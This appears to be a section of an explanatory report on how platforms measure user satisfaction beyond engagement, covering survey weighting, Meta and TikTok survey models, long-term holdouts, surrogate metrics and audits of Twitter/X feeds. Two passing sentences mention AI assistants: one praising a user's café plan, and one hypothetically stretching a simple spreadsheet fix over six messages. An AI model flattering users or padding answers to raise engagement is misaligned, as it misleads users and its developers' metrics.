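The raw figure is 78/120, or 65%, but heavy users gave five-sixths of the answers and make up only half of the people. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by weighting each answer by one divided by the probability that such a person answers. Each heavy user who answered then counts as ten people, and each light user who answered counts as fifty. The corrected figure is 1,100/2,000, or 55%.

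The correction makes the result noisier. If one light user changes her answer, the corrected figure moves by 2.5 percentage points, compared with half a point for a heavy user. The analyst also has to choose between measuring satisfied people and satisfied views. The 55% is the share of satisfied people. If heavy users watch ten times as many videos as light users, the share of satisfied views is (10 × 70% + 40%)/11, or about 67%. Both measures are legitimate, but a team that cares about losing light users should use the share of satisfied people.

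Real systems estimate the chance of answering from many characteristics. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate model that TikTok trained to predict who will submit a survey. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. TikTok then used the weights to train its main model, which predicts the answers. The main model was scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). Among the quarter of people least likely to respond, weighting raised the AUC for the satisfaction question from 0.71 to 0.855.

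Weighting can change the estimated effect of a product change too. When TikTok added its weighted model to the ranking, the share of survey answers complaining of sexual content fell by 1.44% when every answer counted equally and by 3.9% when answers were weighted. Bakhshi and colleagues used a variant that chooses weights to make respondents match the wider population on age, region, activity and time on the platform. After weighting, the two groups differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every characteristic. They also trimmed extreme weights so that a few unusual respondents couldn't dominate the results.

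All these methods assume that, among people who look alike in the data, those who answer are no happier than those who don't. There is good reason to doubt this, because users are more likely to rate items they enjoy, as *PUID* (2026) notes. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 light users are satisfied, and that 4% of those answer, compared with 1.5% of the other 800. That gives 8 satisfied answers and 12 dissatisfied ones, as in the table. The true overall figure would then be 45%, but the analyst would still calculate 55%. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, which is why *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls the assumption untestable. TikTok's good result among reluctant people has the same limitation, since Yu and colleagues could check it only on those who eventually answered.

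A company can partly assess the problem by trying harder to get answers from a small sample of users, for example by paying them or reminding them several times, and comparing their answers with those it usually gets.

### Predicting the missing answers

At Kuaishou, the questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of people who see it click it. A million views yield about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers, along with a million records of how long people watched. If a single model learns from all this data together, the survey answers have almost no influence on it.

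In 2019, Zhao and colleagues described a YouTube system that predicts several kinds of behaviour at once and has a group of "satisfaction objectives" that includes survey responses. *Slate-Aware Ranking for Recommendation* (2023) explains that Zhao's team adapted a multi-gate mixture of experts to reduce conflict between these tasks. The model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and each task has its own gate, a set of weights that determines how much the task uses each expert. The survey task can therefore use what the model has learned from billions of clicks, such as which topics a person likes, without sharing everything with the click task.

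Papers in this field use "satisfaction" loosely. *DSelect-k* (2021) describes a large recommender of similar design whose satisfaction tasks include likes and dislikes. When a platform is said to "optimise for satisfaction", it helps to check whether that means survey answers or like and dislike buttons.

Li and colleagues at Kuaishou separated survey answers from behavioural data further, giving the answers their own small set of adjustable parameters and their own expert networks. This was meant to keep the behavioural data from overwhelming the answers, and the answers from disrupting the main model. They then trained the main model to agree with the survey part using direct preference optimisation, a technique from language-model training that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

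Meta took a simpler route with the User True Interest Survey model for Facebook Reels, which it described in January 2026. Each day the platform picks a random share of viewing sessions and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the responses to correct for sampling and non-response, then converts them to yes or no. It then trains a lightweight layer on top of the main ranking model. Its inputs are mostly the main model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, plus some new features of the user and the video.

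In effect, the layer learns from surveys how much each predicted action should count as evidence of interest, so nobody has to pick the weights by hand. Its output is still largely a recombination of predicted engagement, so although creators can't easily rig a random survey, they can still inflate the signals the layer uses to predict survey answers.

Meta compared the new model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests:

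| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that are right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of videos marked as a match that really match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the method finds | 45.4% | 66.1% |

When the old rules marked a video as matching someone's interests, they were wrong more than half the time. The new model is clearly better, but it is still wrong more than a third of the time.

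One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of around 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual survey responses. Such predictions account for only about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04), but they can still be useful. Suppose half of all views satisfy people, and the platform sorts views into a better and a worse half by prediction. With a correlation of 0.2 between the sorting and the answers, 60% of the views in the better half satisfy people, compared with 40% in the worse half. A person would notice that difference over a few hundred videos, even though the prediction for any one of them is not much better than chance. Several platforms also found that the same model did better on some subjects or users than on others, which an average can hide. A team may therefore need extra answers about politics even if it has plenty about cats. YouTube keeps some responses out of training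 so that it can check its predictions against them.

### Adding the prediction to the ranking

TikTok adds the predicted answers to a video's score. For each answer option, the system multiplies the predicted probability that the person would choose it by the option's weight. After the full launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Meta modestly boosts Reels when predicted interest is high and demotes them when it is low. Meta also uses the survey model at an earlier stage, to find more candidate videos that suit a person's interests.

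Meta tested the system on more than 10 million people and reported 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones, a 5.2% increase in total engagement and 0.34% fewer violations of its content rules. The better ratings are the least surprising result, because the system ranked videos by predicted answers to the same survey question, but they show that the predictions work on live traffic. The increase in engagement is more informative, because it suggests that Meta didn't have to give up engagement to get better ratings. Meta says retention also improved, but gives no figure for it and no margins of error.

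### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues, also at Meta, looked for a survey question that would predict retention directly. Their measure, Retentive Relevance, asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers compared it with two established questions, one asking whether the video was worth the user's time and the other how closely it matched the user's interests. The surveys ran separately in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

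The answers were correlated but not interchangeable. Retentive Relevance had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest matching, based on people's average answers within a type of content. It correlated more strongly with "worth your time" for videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself projects (0.69 versus 0.55), and with interest matching for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.65 versus 0.51).

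The researchers then built a model to predict whether a person would come back the next day. The baseline already knew her activity over the past 28 days, what she had done that day, how she had interacted with the video and some demographic facts. They added one survey answer at a time:

| Added to the baseline | Answers collected | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
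|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the new question made a statistically significant difference. For low-signal users (people with little recorded history), a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

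To rank with the question, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression on the answers, leaving out the neutral ones, and used its estimate p to adjust each video's score:

- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, change nothing.

With invented values of 0.1 for α and 0.5 for β, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.1, one with p = 0.60 is unchanged, and one with p = 0.28 loses 0.05. The researchers set the upper and lower thresholds so that 80% of boosts and 60% of demotions would be correct by the survey's standard. The other 40% of demotions would be mistakes, which is presumably why the penalty starts at zero and grows gradually.

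In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (± 0.026), the like rate rose by 0.169%, and skips fell by 0.188%. The biggest changes were in complaints, with reported content down by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback down by 2.6%. The paper describes these changes as percentage points in its text but as percentages in its table, and only percentages make sense for sessions. The table lists only significant changes, so it is unclear how many other measures did not change significantly.

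### Whether intent to return is satisfaction

One could object that this question just measures retention in another form. A man who scrolls until one in the morning and regrets it can truthfully say that he's very likely to be back for more of the same, and so can the woman whose assistant praised her café plan. The company can't learn from either answer whether the product did them any good. Bakhshi and colleagues' preparatory interviews with eight people support the objection, because participants clearly distinguished "Was this good?" from "Will I come back for more like this?" The researchers count that distinction as evidence that their question measures something new.

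The offline improvement is also suspiciously large. The model already includes a user's last 28 days of activity, so it would be odd if her opinion of one randomly chosen video did so much to predict whether she opens the app tomorrow. Her answer more likely reflects, in part, her plans for the app in general. If so, it will predict return very well but be of little use for ranking, because a feed chooses between videos for the same person, and her general plans are the same for all of them. The live test's 0.03% rise in sessions fits this explanation, although the offline and online figures measure different things and can't be compared directly.

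Still, the question adds information that retention doesn't provide. Each answer is tied to a particular video, unlike a return visit, so the ranking system can learn from it. The answers also correlate fairly strongly (0.63) with answers to "worth your time." And complaints fell, which one would not expect if the ranking had merely found more compulsive videos.

The result for "worth your time" is more troubling. In this data, whether people found a video worthwhile did not improve predictions of whether they came back the next day. A day may be too short for disappointed users to leave, and Bakhshi and colleagues claim only short-term effects. But a company that picks its survey questions by how well they predict return will tend to discard those that measure something else. Participants at the workshop had also found that some survey models correlated with long-term retention and others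 did not, depending on the wording.

Intent to return is a reasonable surrogate for retention, and a company that uses it should describe it that way. To find out whether people are more satisfied, the company would have to ask users in both arms of the A/B test a different question, such as "worth your time". Bakhshi and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Surveys about the product as a whole

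User-level surveys ask about the experience as a whole, but ordinary ranking changes rarely change their results. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 was about as big as ranking changes get. In one holdout test, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction, and changes in other measures of satisfaction with the feed were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. An internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

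Surveys need very large samples to detect small changes. Suppose 30% of people give the top answer and a team wants to detect a rise of half a percentage point. By the usual rule of thumb, each group needs 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.005² answers, or about 134,000. If 2% of people respond, the team must survey nearly seven million people per group. A smaller test could easily miss the rise, so a flat result would be weak evidence that nothing changed. Cunningham and colleagues add that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

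Narrow questions work better than broad ones. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% while general well-being didn't change. YouTube has asked people to tick what was wrong with their homepage that day, such as too many clickbait videos or too many spoilers. Answers like these identify problems a team can fix. Beaupré said his team tested hard limits on repetition after viewers complained in surveys about seeing the same recommendation too often.

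Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app. One of these platforms recommended such surveys as a middle way between questions about single items and questions about life in general. However, the surveys miss anyone whose last session was bad enough to make them leave for good.

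## Testing whether a change still helps after months

People who have left for good don't answer surveys, so to find out whether a change drives people away, a company has to run its experiment long enough for them to leave. A launch test of a week or two is too short, because users may need months to learn that the headlines disappoint them or that most notifications are pointless.

### Cases where the sign changed

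YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Three weeks later, watch time was down 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. A team that judged the change on a three-week test would have dropped it.

Facebook ran roughly the opposite experiment, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down low-quality posts. The most important of these terms targeted clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements). After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

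Cunningham and colleagues report both cases secondhand. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, as quoted in a 2017 book by Doerr, and the two-year Facebook result comes from a 2023 book by Horwitz. The workshop paper gives no size for either long-run effect.

This is probably because engagement mostly measures immediate appeal. In a separate essay, Cunningham, the workshop paper's first author, compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland apples. Shoppers would buy fewer only after a few disappointing ones. The Facebook test may understate the damage, because publishers were still writing for the ordinary feed, which penalised clickbait. If Facebook had removed the penalties for everyone, publishers would presumably have produced more clickbait.

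These cases don't show how often short tests mislead, because a company has more reason to talk about a surprising reversal than about a year-long test whose results matched those of the first two weeks. Cunningham also writes that many ranking changes move short-run and long-run measures in the same direction.

### Fewer notifications

A notification brings some people back to the app straight away, so sending fewer almost always looks bad at first. Facebook's data scientists tested sending only a few, chosen by criteria such as whether a model predicted that the person would rate the notification 5 out of 5 in a survey. Visits fell, but the team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the product more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end the people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others.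 The blog post *Analytics at Meta* (exde601e, 2023) quotes the team's account, which attributes the gain to people opening the app more of their own accord. The account gives no effect sizes or margins of error, so it supports the direction of the effect but is little help in judging its size.

Instagram's engineers reduced notifications by predicting how much each one would raise a person's chance of opening the app, instead of predicting clicks. A model that predicts clicks will favour people who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose Anna opens Instagram on 95% of days when she gets a notification and 94% of days when she doesn't, while for Ben the figures are 30% and 10%. A click model would favour Anna, but the notification adds only 1 percentage point to her chance of opening the app and adds 20 to Ben's. According to Meta (2022), the change allowed Instagram to send substantially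 fewer notifications than it did with the click model, with no decline in engagement.

A later system also penalises repetition, such as several notifications about the same author. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that the system significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the share that people clicked. The higher click rate is weak evidence of a better experience, because dropping the notifications people are least likely to click raises the rate even if nobody's behaviour changes.

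### Google's study of ads

Google has published a more detailed method for measuring slow changes in behaviour. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how seeing bad ads on Google's search page makes people less willing to click on later ones, while seeing good ads makes them more willing.

An ordinary A/B test hides this learning even if it runs for months. A group that sees more ads has more ads to click on, and that immediate difference is usually much larger than the gradual change in attitude. The immediate difference also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Google's team found it basically impossible to adjust for these variations statistically, so they changed the experiment.

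Their simplest solution is a post-period, in which both groups see the same ads for a while after the treatment ends. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups saw before, but the team can't measure it until the treatment is over.

To follow the change as it happens, Google adds a second group. Each day it draws a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally sees the standard ads, and shows them the new version for that day only. This fresh group and the long-running group see the same version that day and differ only in what they saw before. If the fresh group clicks on 10% of ads and the long-running group on 9.5%, long exposure has cut people's willingness to click by a twentieth.

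Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along a curve of roughly this form:

Learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

L is the eventual change, and τ determines how long learning takes. In an example with invented numbers, showing more ads raises ad clicks by 5% at once but eventually lowers people's willingness to click by 8%, with τ equal to 60 days.

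| Time since the change | Willingness to click | Total ad clicks |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +5.0% |
| 14 days | −1.7% | +3.3% |
| 90 days | −6.2% | −1.5% |
| Long run | −8.0% | −3.4% |

At two weeks the change looks like a clear success, because people have learned only about a fifth of what they eventually will. Hohnhold and colleagues found strong long-term effects of this kind on phones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years. They report that the cut benefited both users and the business.

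Even a month-long test can show the right direction of an effect but underestimate its size. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads for 21 months. More ads led people to listen less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

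Long tests also create a problem because some people leave before the end. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 users to each group. A year later, the control group has 800 active users averaging 10 sessions a week, and the treatment group has 600 averaging 12. The average active user in the treatment group has 20% more sessions, but the group's weekly total is 7,200, compared with 8,000 in the control group. The change reduced total sessions by 10%, mainly by driving away light users. Analysts should divide total sessions by the number of users originally assigned to each group, counting those who left as zero.

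Google had a version of this problem because it identified browsers by cookies, small files that people can delete. Colleagues asked whether the long-term effects were only a quirk of cookies that had lasted for months. Hohnhold and coauthors replied that ad quality predicted the size of the effects, which would be odd if cookies were the cause.

### Ranked and chronological feeds

Experiments that compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, where the newest posts come first, suggest that ranking by predicted engagement does not drive people away in the long run, even though the clickbait cases might seem to imply that it does.

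| Experiment | Result for people with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer impressions a day, according to a 2022 paper |

Twitter kept about 1% of its users on a chronological feed for years, so the difference it found can't come from the novelty of a new feed. Several platforms at the workshop had run similar experiments and found that time spent and retention were substantially lower with chronological feeds, with effects that lasted for months or years. Cunningham estimates that ranked feeds typically increase the long-run number of daily users by 1 to 9% and time spent by 10 to 99%. The Facebook and Instagram test results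 didn't include daily users, so outsiders have good evidence about time spent but must rely largely on practitioners' accounts for retention.

The experiments compare whole ranking systems with mostly unranked feeds. The ranked feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement, including quality scores, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters. The experiments therefore don't conflict with Facebook's two-year result. Ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users than showing the newest posts first, and adding a penalty for clickbait keeps even more.

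The chronological feeds did not have better content either. In the 2020 experiments, the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher in Facebook's chronological feed than in its ranked feed, and 20% higher on Instagram. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher in the chronological group. Switching to chronological feeds to reduce misinformation would probably increase it unless the quality filters stayed in place.

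### What the 2020 experiments found about attitudes

Guess and colleagues, academics working with Meta, ran the 2020 experiments during the US presidential election. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) explains that consenting users got a chronological feed instead of the usual one. They saw more political content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

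Cunningham (2023) objects to how people have described this result. "No effect" here means no effect larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. On a bell-shaped scale, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The experiments therefore rule out large changes over a few months, but not small ones or changes that build up over years.

The result may also depend on whether a test switches the algorithm on or off. Guess and colleagues switched it off for people who had already used it, perhaps for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both changes on 4,965 American users over about seven weeks in 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it.

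| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Gauthier and colleagues think the results differ because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after switching back. The chronological feed continued to show those accounts. But the two columns describe different kinds of people. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and those who chose it may react differently to an algorithm. Avoiding this problem would require a comparison of people who had never used either feed.

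The same problem affects any holdout that a company creates late. If the company removes a feature from a random group of people who have had it for three years, it learns what happens when people lose the feature, but the effects of those three years may persist in both groups. To measure the full effect, the company has to assign people to groups when they first sign up.

### Predicting the long run from a short test

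Companies can't wait a year before every launch, so they use surrogates. An analyst uses past data to fit a model that predicts a long-term outcome, such as whether someone is still a user after a year, from measures available within two weeks, such as sessions and complaints. To test a new change, she runs a two-week A/B test, uses the model to predict the long-term outcome in each arm, and compares the predictions.

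With several short-term measures, the simplest version is a weighted sum:

Predicted long-run effect = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

Each b is how much the long-term outcome differed in past data when that measure was one unit higher and the others were the same.

This requires the strong assumption that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the measures in the model, so two people with the same short-term measures must be equally likely to stay, whether or not they got the change. The relationship between those measures and the long-term outcome in the past data must also hold for the people in the new test.

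Suppose a company's past data show that users with one more session a week are 5 percentage points more likely to still be users after a year. The company tests sending more notifications, and the average rises from 4.0 to 4.4 sessions a week.

| | Old notifications | More notifications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per week | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| Predicted chance of staying | 70% | 72% | +2 points |
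| Actual share who stay | 70% | 69% | −1 point |

The predicted gain is 5 × 0.4 = 2 points, so the company launches the notifications. A year later, it has lost 1 point instead. If an extra session really does add 5 points, the notifications must have taken away 3 points in some other way, for instance by annoying people until they deleted the app. The model can't capture that loss because it didn't come through the number of sessions.

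The 5 points may also have been too high from the start, because keen users both open the app more and stay longer. Sessions that people start because their phone buzzed are probably worth less than ones they start because they want something. The extra sessions might then add nothing, and an annoyance effect of only 1 point would explain the loss. The year-end result fits both explanations, and a bigger sample in the two-week test would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

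One remedy is to add short-term measures that cover the missing route. If the change makes 10 more people in every 100 turn off notifications, and past users who did so were 30 percentage points less likely to stay, that adds 0.10 × 30 = 3 points of predicted loss. The total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, which is right. But someone has to think of the measure beforehand, and people who turn off notifications may already have been likely to leave.

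A better remedy is to fit the model to past experiments instead of past users. Each data point pairs the short-term effects of one finished long experiment with its long-term effect. Because each experiment assigned people at random, enthusiastic users are equally common in both arms and can't create a false link. Google did this for ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that an ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to predicted how people's willingness to click would change. Google then used such predictions to decide which ads to show.

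Long experiments yield very little data, since each of Google's data points usually took about three months to collect. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that some of their experiments tested similar ideas, so an analyst who fits the model to some experiments and then checks it on a near-copy will overestimate its accuracy. They recommend keeping similar experiments together when splitting the data, and using simple models that people can interpret. Their model predicted the effects of many changes to ad ranking and the number of ads, but the team found changes to the page's design much harder to understand and left them out.

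Developers of AI assistants will have even less past data to use, because their products are only a few years old. They also replace the underlying models often, so a relationship between short-term metrics and long-term outcomes fitted to last year's assistant may not hold for this year's. Developers therefore need to check a surrogate model regularly against holdouts that run for months, especially for changes that increase usage by reminding people to come back.

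### Reasons for coming back

Long-run retention is a better proxy for lasting satisfaction than two weeks of clicks, but even a perfect ten-year holdout records only that people came back. They may return out of habit, or because their friends or old conversations are there. Someone who regularly scrolls until one in the morning and regrets it would count as a retained user for the entire experiment.

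One of Facebook's holdouts lets researchers compare how much people use a product with how much they value it. Since 2013 the company has assigned a random group of new accounts, about 0.5% of all users by 2022, to see almost no ads. In 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Meta, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including users from this group and users who saw ads as normal. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a given sum, which ranged from $5 to $100 in the United States. Each answer had a 2% chance of becoming a real offer, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

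People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't. But the median payment they wanted to give up Facebook was $31.04, compared with $31.95 for people without ads, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that time spent is probably a poor guide to how ads affect users' welfare.

That is plausible, but this study can't establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −$3.06 to +$1.25, which only just includes the $3.00 drop that a 9.4% fall in value would mean. The survey also reached only people who were still using Facebook, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away for good, and those who remained may have valued it more than average.

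Asking for a price doesn't fully solve the problem of habit either. A person might demand $30 to give up an app for a month because the first few days would be unpleasant, and still be happier at the end of the month without it.

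## Checking engagement against what users endorse on reflection

Someone who demands $30 to give up an app for a month, and then enjoys the month, has conflicting preferences. Most ranking systems can't represent this conflict, because they treat what a person does as evidence of what she wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what can go wrong when a platform aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl.

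### Two selves and one feed

In the model, a person looks at one item after another, and two selves share control over whether she continues. If the current item appeals to her impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her deliberating self decides. It also decides whether to open the app, and it can foresee how sessions tend to go. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberating self's preferences as the person's real ones.

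The model has four quantities:

- **Moreishness, p:** the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that she carries on automatically.
- **Span, q:** the probability, after each item, that the deliberating self still wants more.
- **Value, v:** the average worth of an item to the deliberating self while it still wants more. After that, items are worth nothing to it.
- **Outside option, W:** what she would gain by spending the time on something else instead of one more item.

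A session has two phases. In the first, she still wants more. This phase ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase she has had enough, but each item has a probability p of pulling her into another. She sees p/(1 − p) more items on average and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

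Engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If her expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both are zero. With W = 1, three kinds of content compare as follows:

| Content | p | q | v | Utility | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 | 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 |
| More moreish | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Long and thin | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 | 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 |

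Making the content more moreish raises engagement by 56% and cuts utility by 71%. All the extra items come after the user has had enough. The long, thin content is no more moreish than the starting point, but it more than doubles engagement and leaves her 29% worse off. It takes longer to give her what she came for, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content isn't the most useful, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. If an assistant spread a simple spreadsheet fix over six messages, its engagement would mislead its developers in the second way.

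The model also reproduces a familiar pattern in which a platform's heaviest users suddenly quit. Suppose a team raises p in small steps from the starting point. Average session length rises with each step, reaching nearly four items at p = 0.66, so every launch test up to then would look like a success. At p = 0.67, the user's expected utility turns negative and she stops opening the app.

Some moreishness can still be good for people, because they may also enjoy the content that hooks them. If value rises with moreishness as v = 2 + p and q stays at 0.5, utility is highest at p ≈ 0.29. Engagement keeps rising until p ≈ 0.78, where utility has fallen to zero. In this example, engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only up to p ≈ 0.29. It is also a good guide wherever no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to a menu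 of salads.

### Telling good engagement from bad

A platform that records only session length can't tell whether p or q has gone up. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out, and the simplest is to count how many people use the platform. Suppose half of users have an outside option of W = 1 and the other half have a better one, W = 1.5. Both groups use the app at first. If the content becomes more moreish, the second group's utility from using the app would be 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so they stay away. The average session among people who still use the app rises from 2.25 items to 3.5, but the average across everyone falls from 2.25 to 1.75.

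A platform can also survey people after a session about how satisfied they are and compare their answers with the session's length. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very hard to stop consuming. Or the platform can ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the second row of the table, the person wanted two items on average and saw 3.5, so she didn't want 43% of what she saw. Reducing that percentage isn't a sensible goal in itself, because people who never open the app also see nothing they didn't want.

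Design changes can also help show whether users endorse their engagement. A suggested break gives users a chance to consider whether to continue. If many leave straight after one, they had probably had enough already. Autoplay lets people continue without making that decision. If it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A developer could run a similar test on an assistant by removing the offer of further help from the end of its answers for some users. The developer could then ask users with and without the offer whether they got what they came for.

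All of this is theory. The model leaves out habits that build up over months, and it can't show how much of any real feed resembles potato chips.

### What Twitter's algorithm showed people

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked real users directly what they valued. Milli had earlier helped to develop the anchor method, which infers value from behaviour.

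In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, said whether it was political, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it ("yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1).

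The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
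| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Anger stood out even more among political tweets, where authors' anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher than in the comparison tweets. The comparison tweets came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so that choice doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' tone and politics, and got similar results.

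The last two rows matter most here, and people often overstate them. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, which suggests that it did at least a little better than the newest-first feed on non-political tweets. It did worse only on political tweets. But the overall preference was just 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny given that, in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm kept people on the site much longer than a chronological feed did. Most of that extra time must have come from something other than tweets people said they wanted more of.

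Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, and it made readers happier. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and there were fewer tweets from that side.

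So people's stated preferences are also biased, and ranking by them could make a feed more one-sided. The effect may depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Politics may be different because people prefer their own side even after thinking about it. Milli and colleagues also tested a variant of the simulated feed that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

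The simulation was exploratory, and it could choose only from twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. Participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% versus 43%). The audit covers only two weeks, and the algorithm has since gone through several years of changes.

### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) made a more recent check in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants reported how important each of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, was to them. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed.

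The researchers then compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm boosted. The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was slightly positive for Republicans, so the finding is much firmer for Democrats.

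Replies may explain part of the gap:

| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

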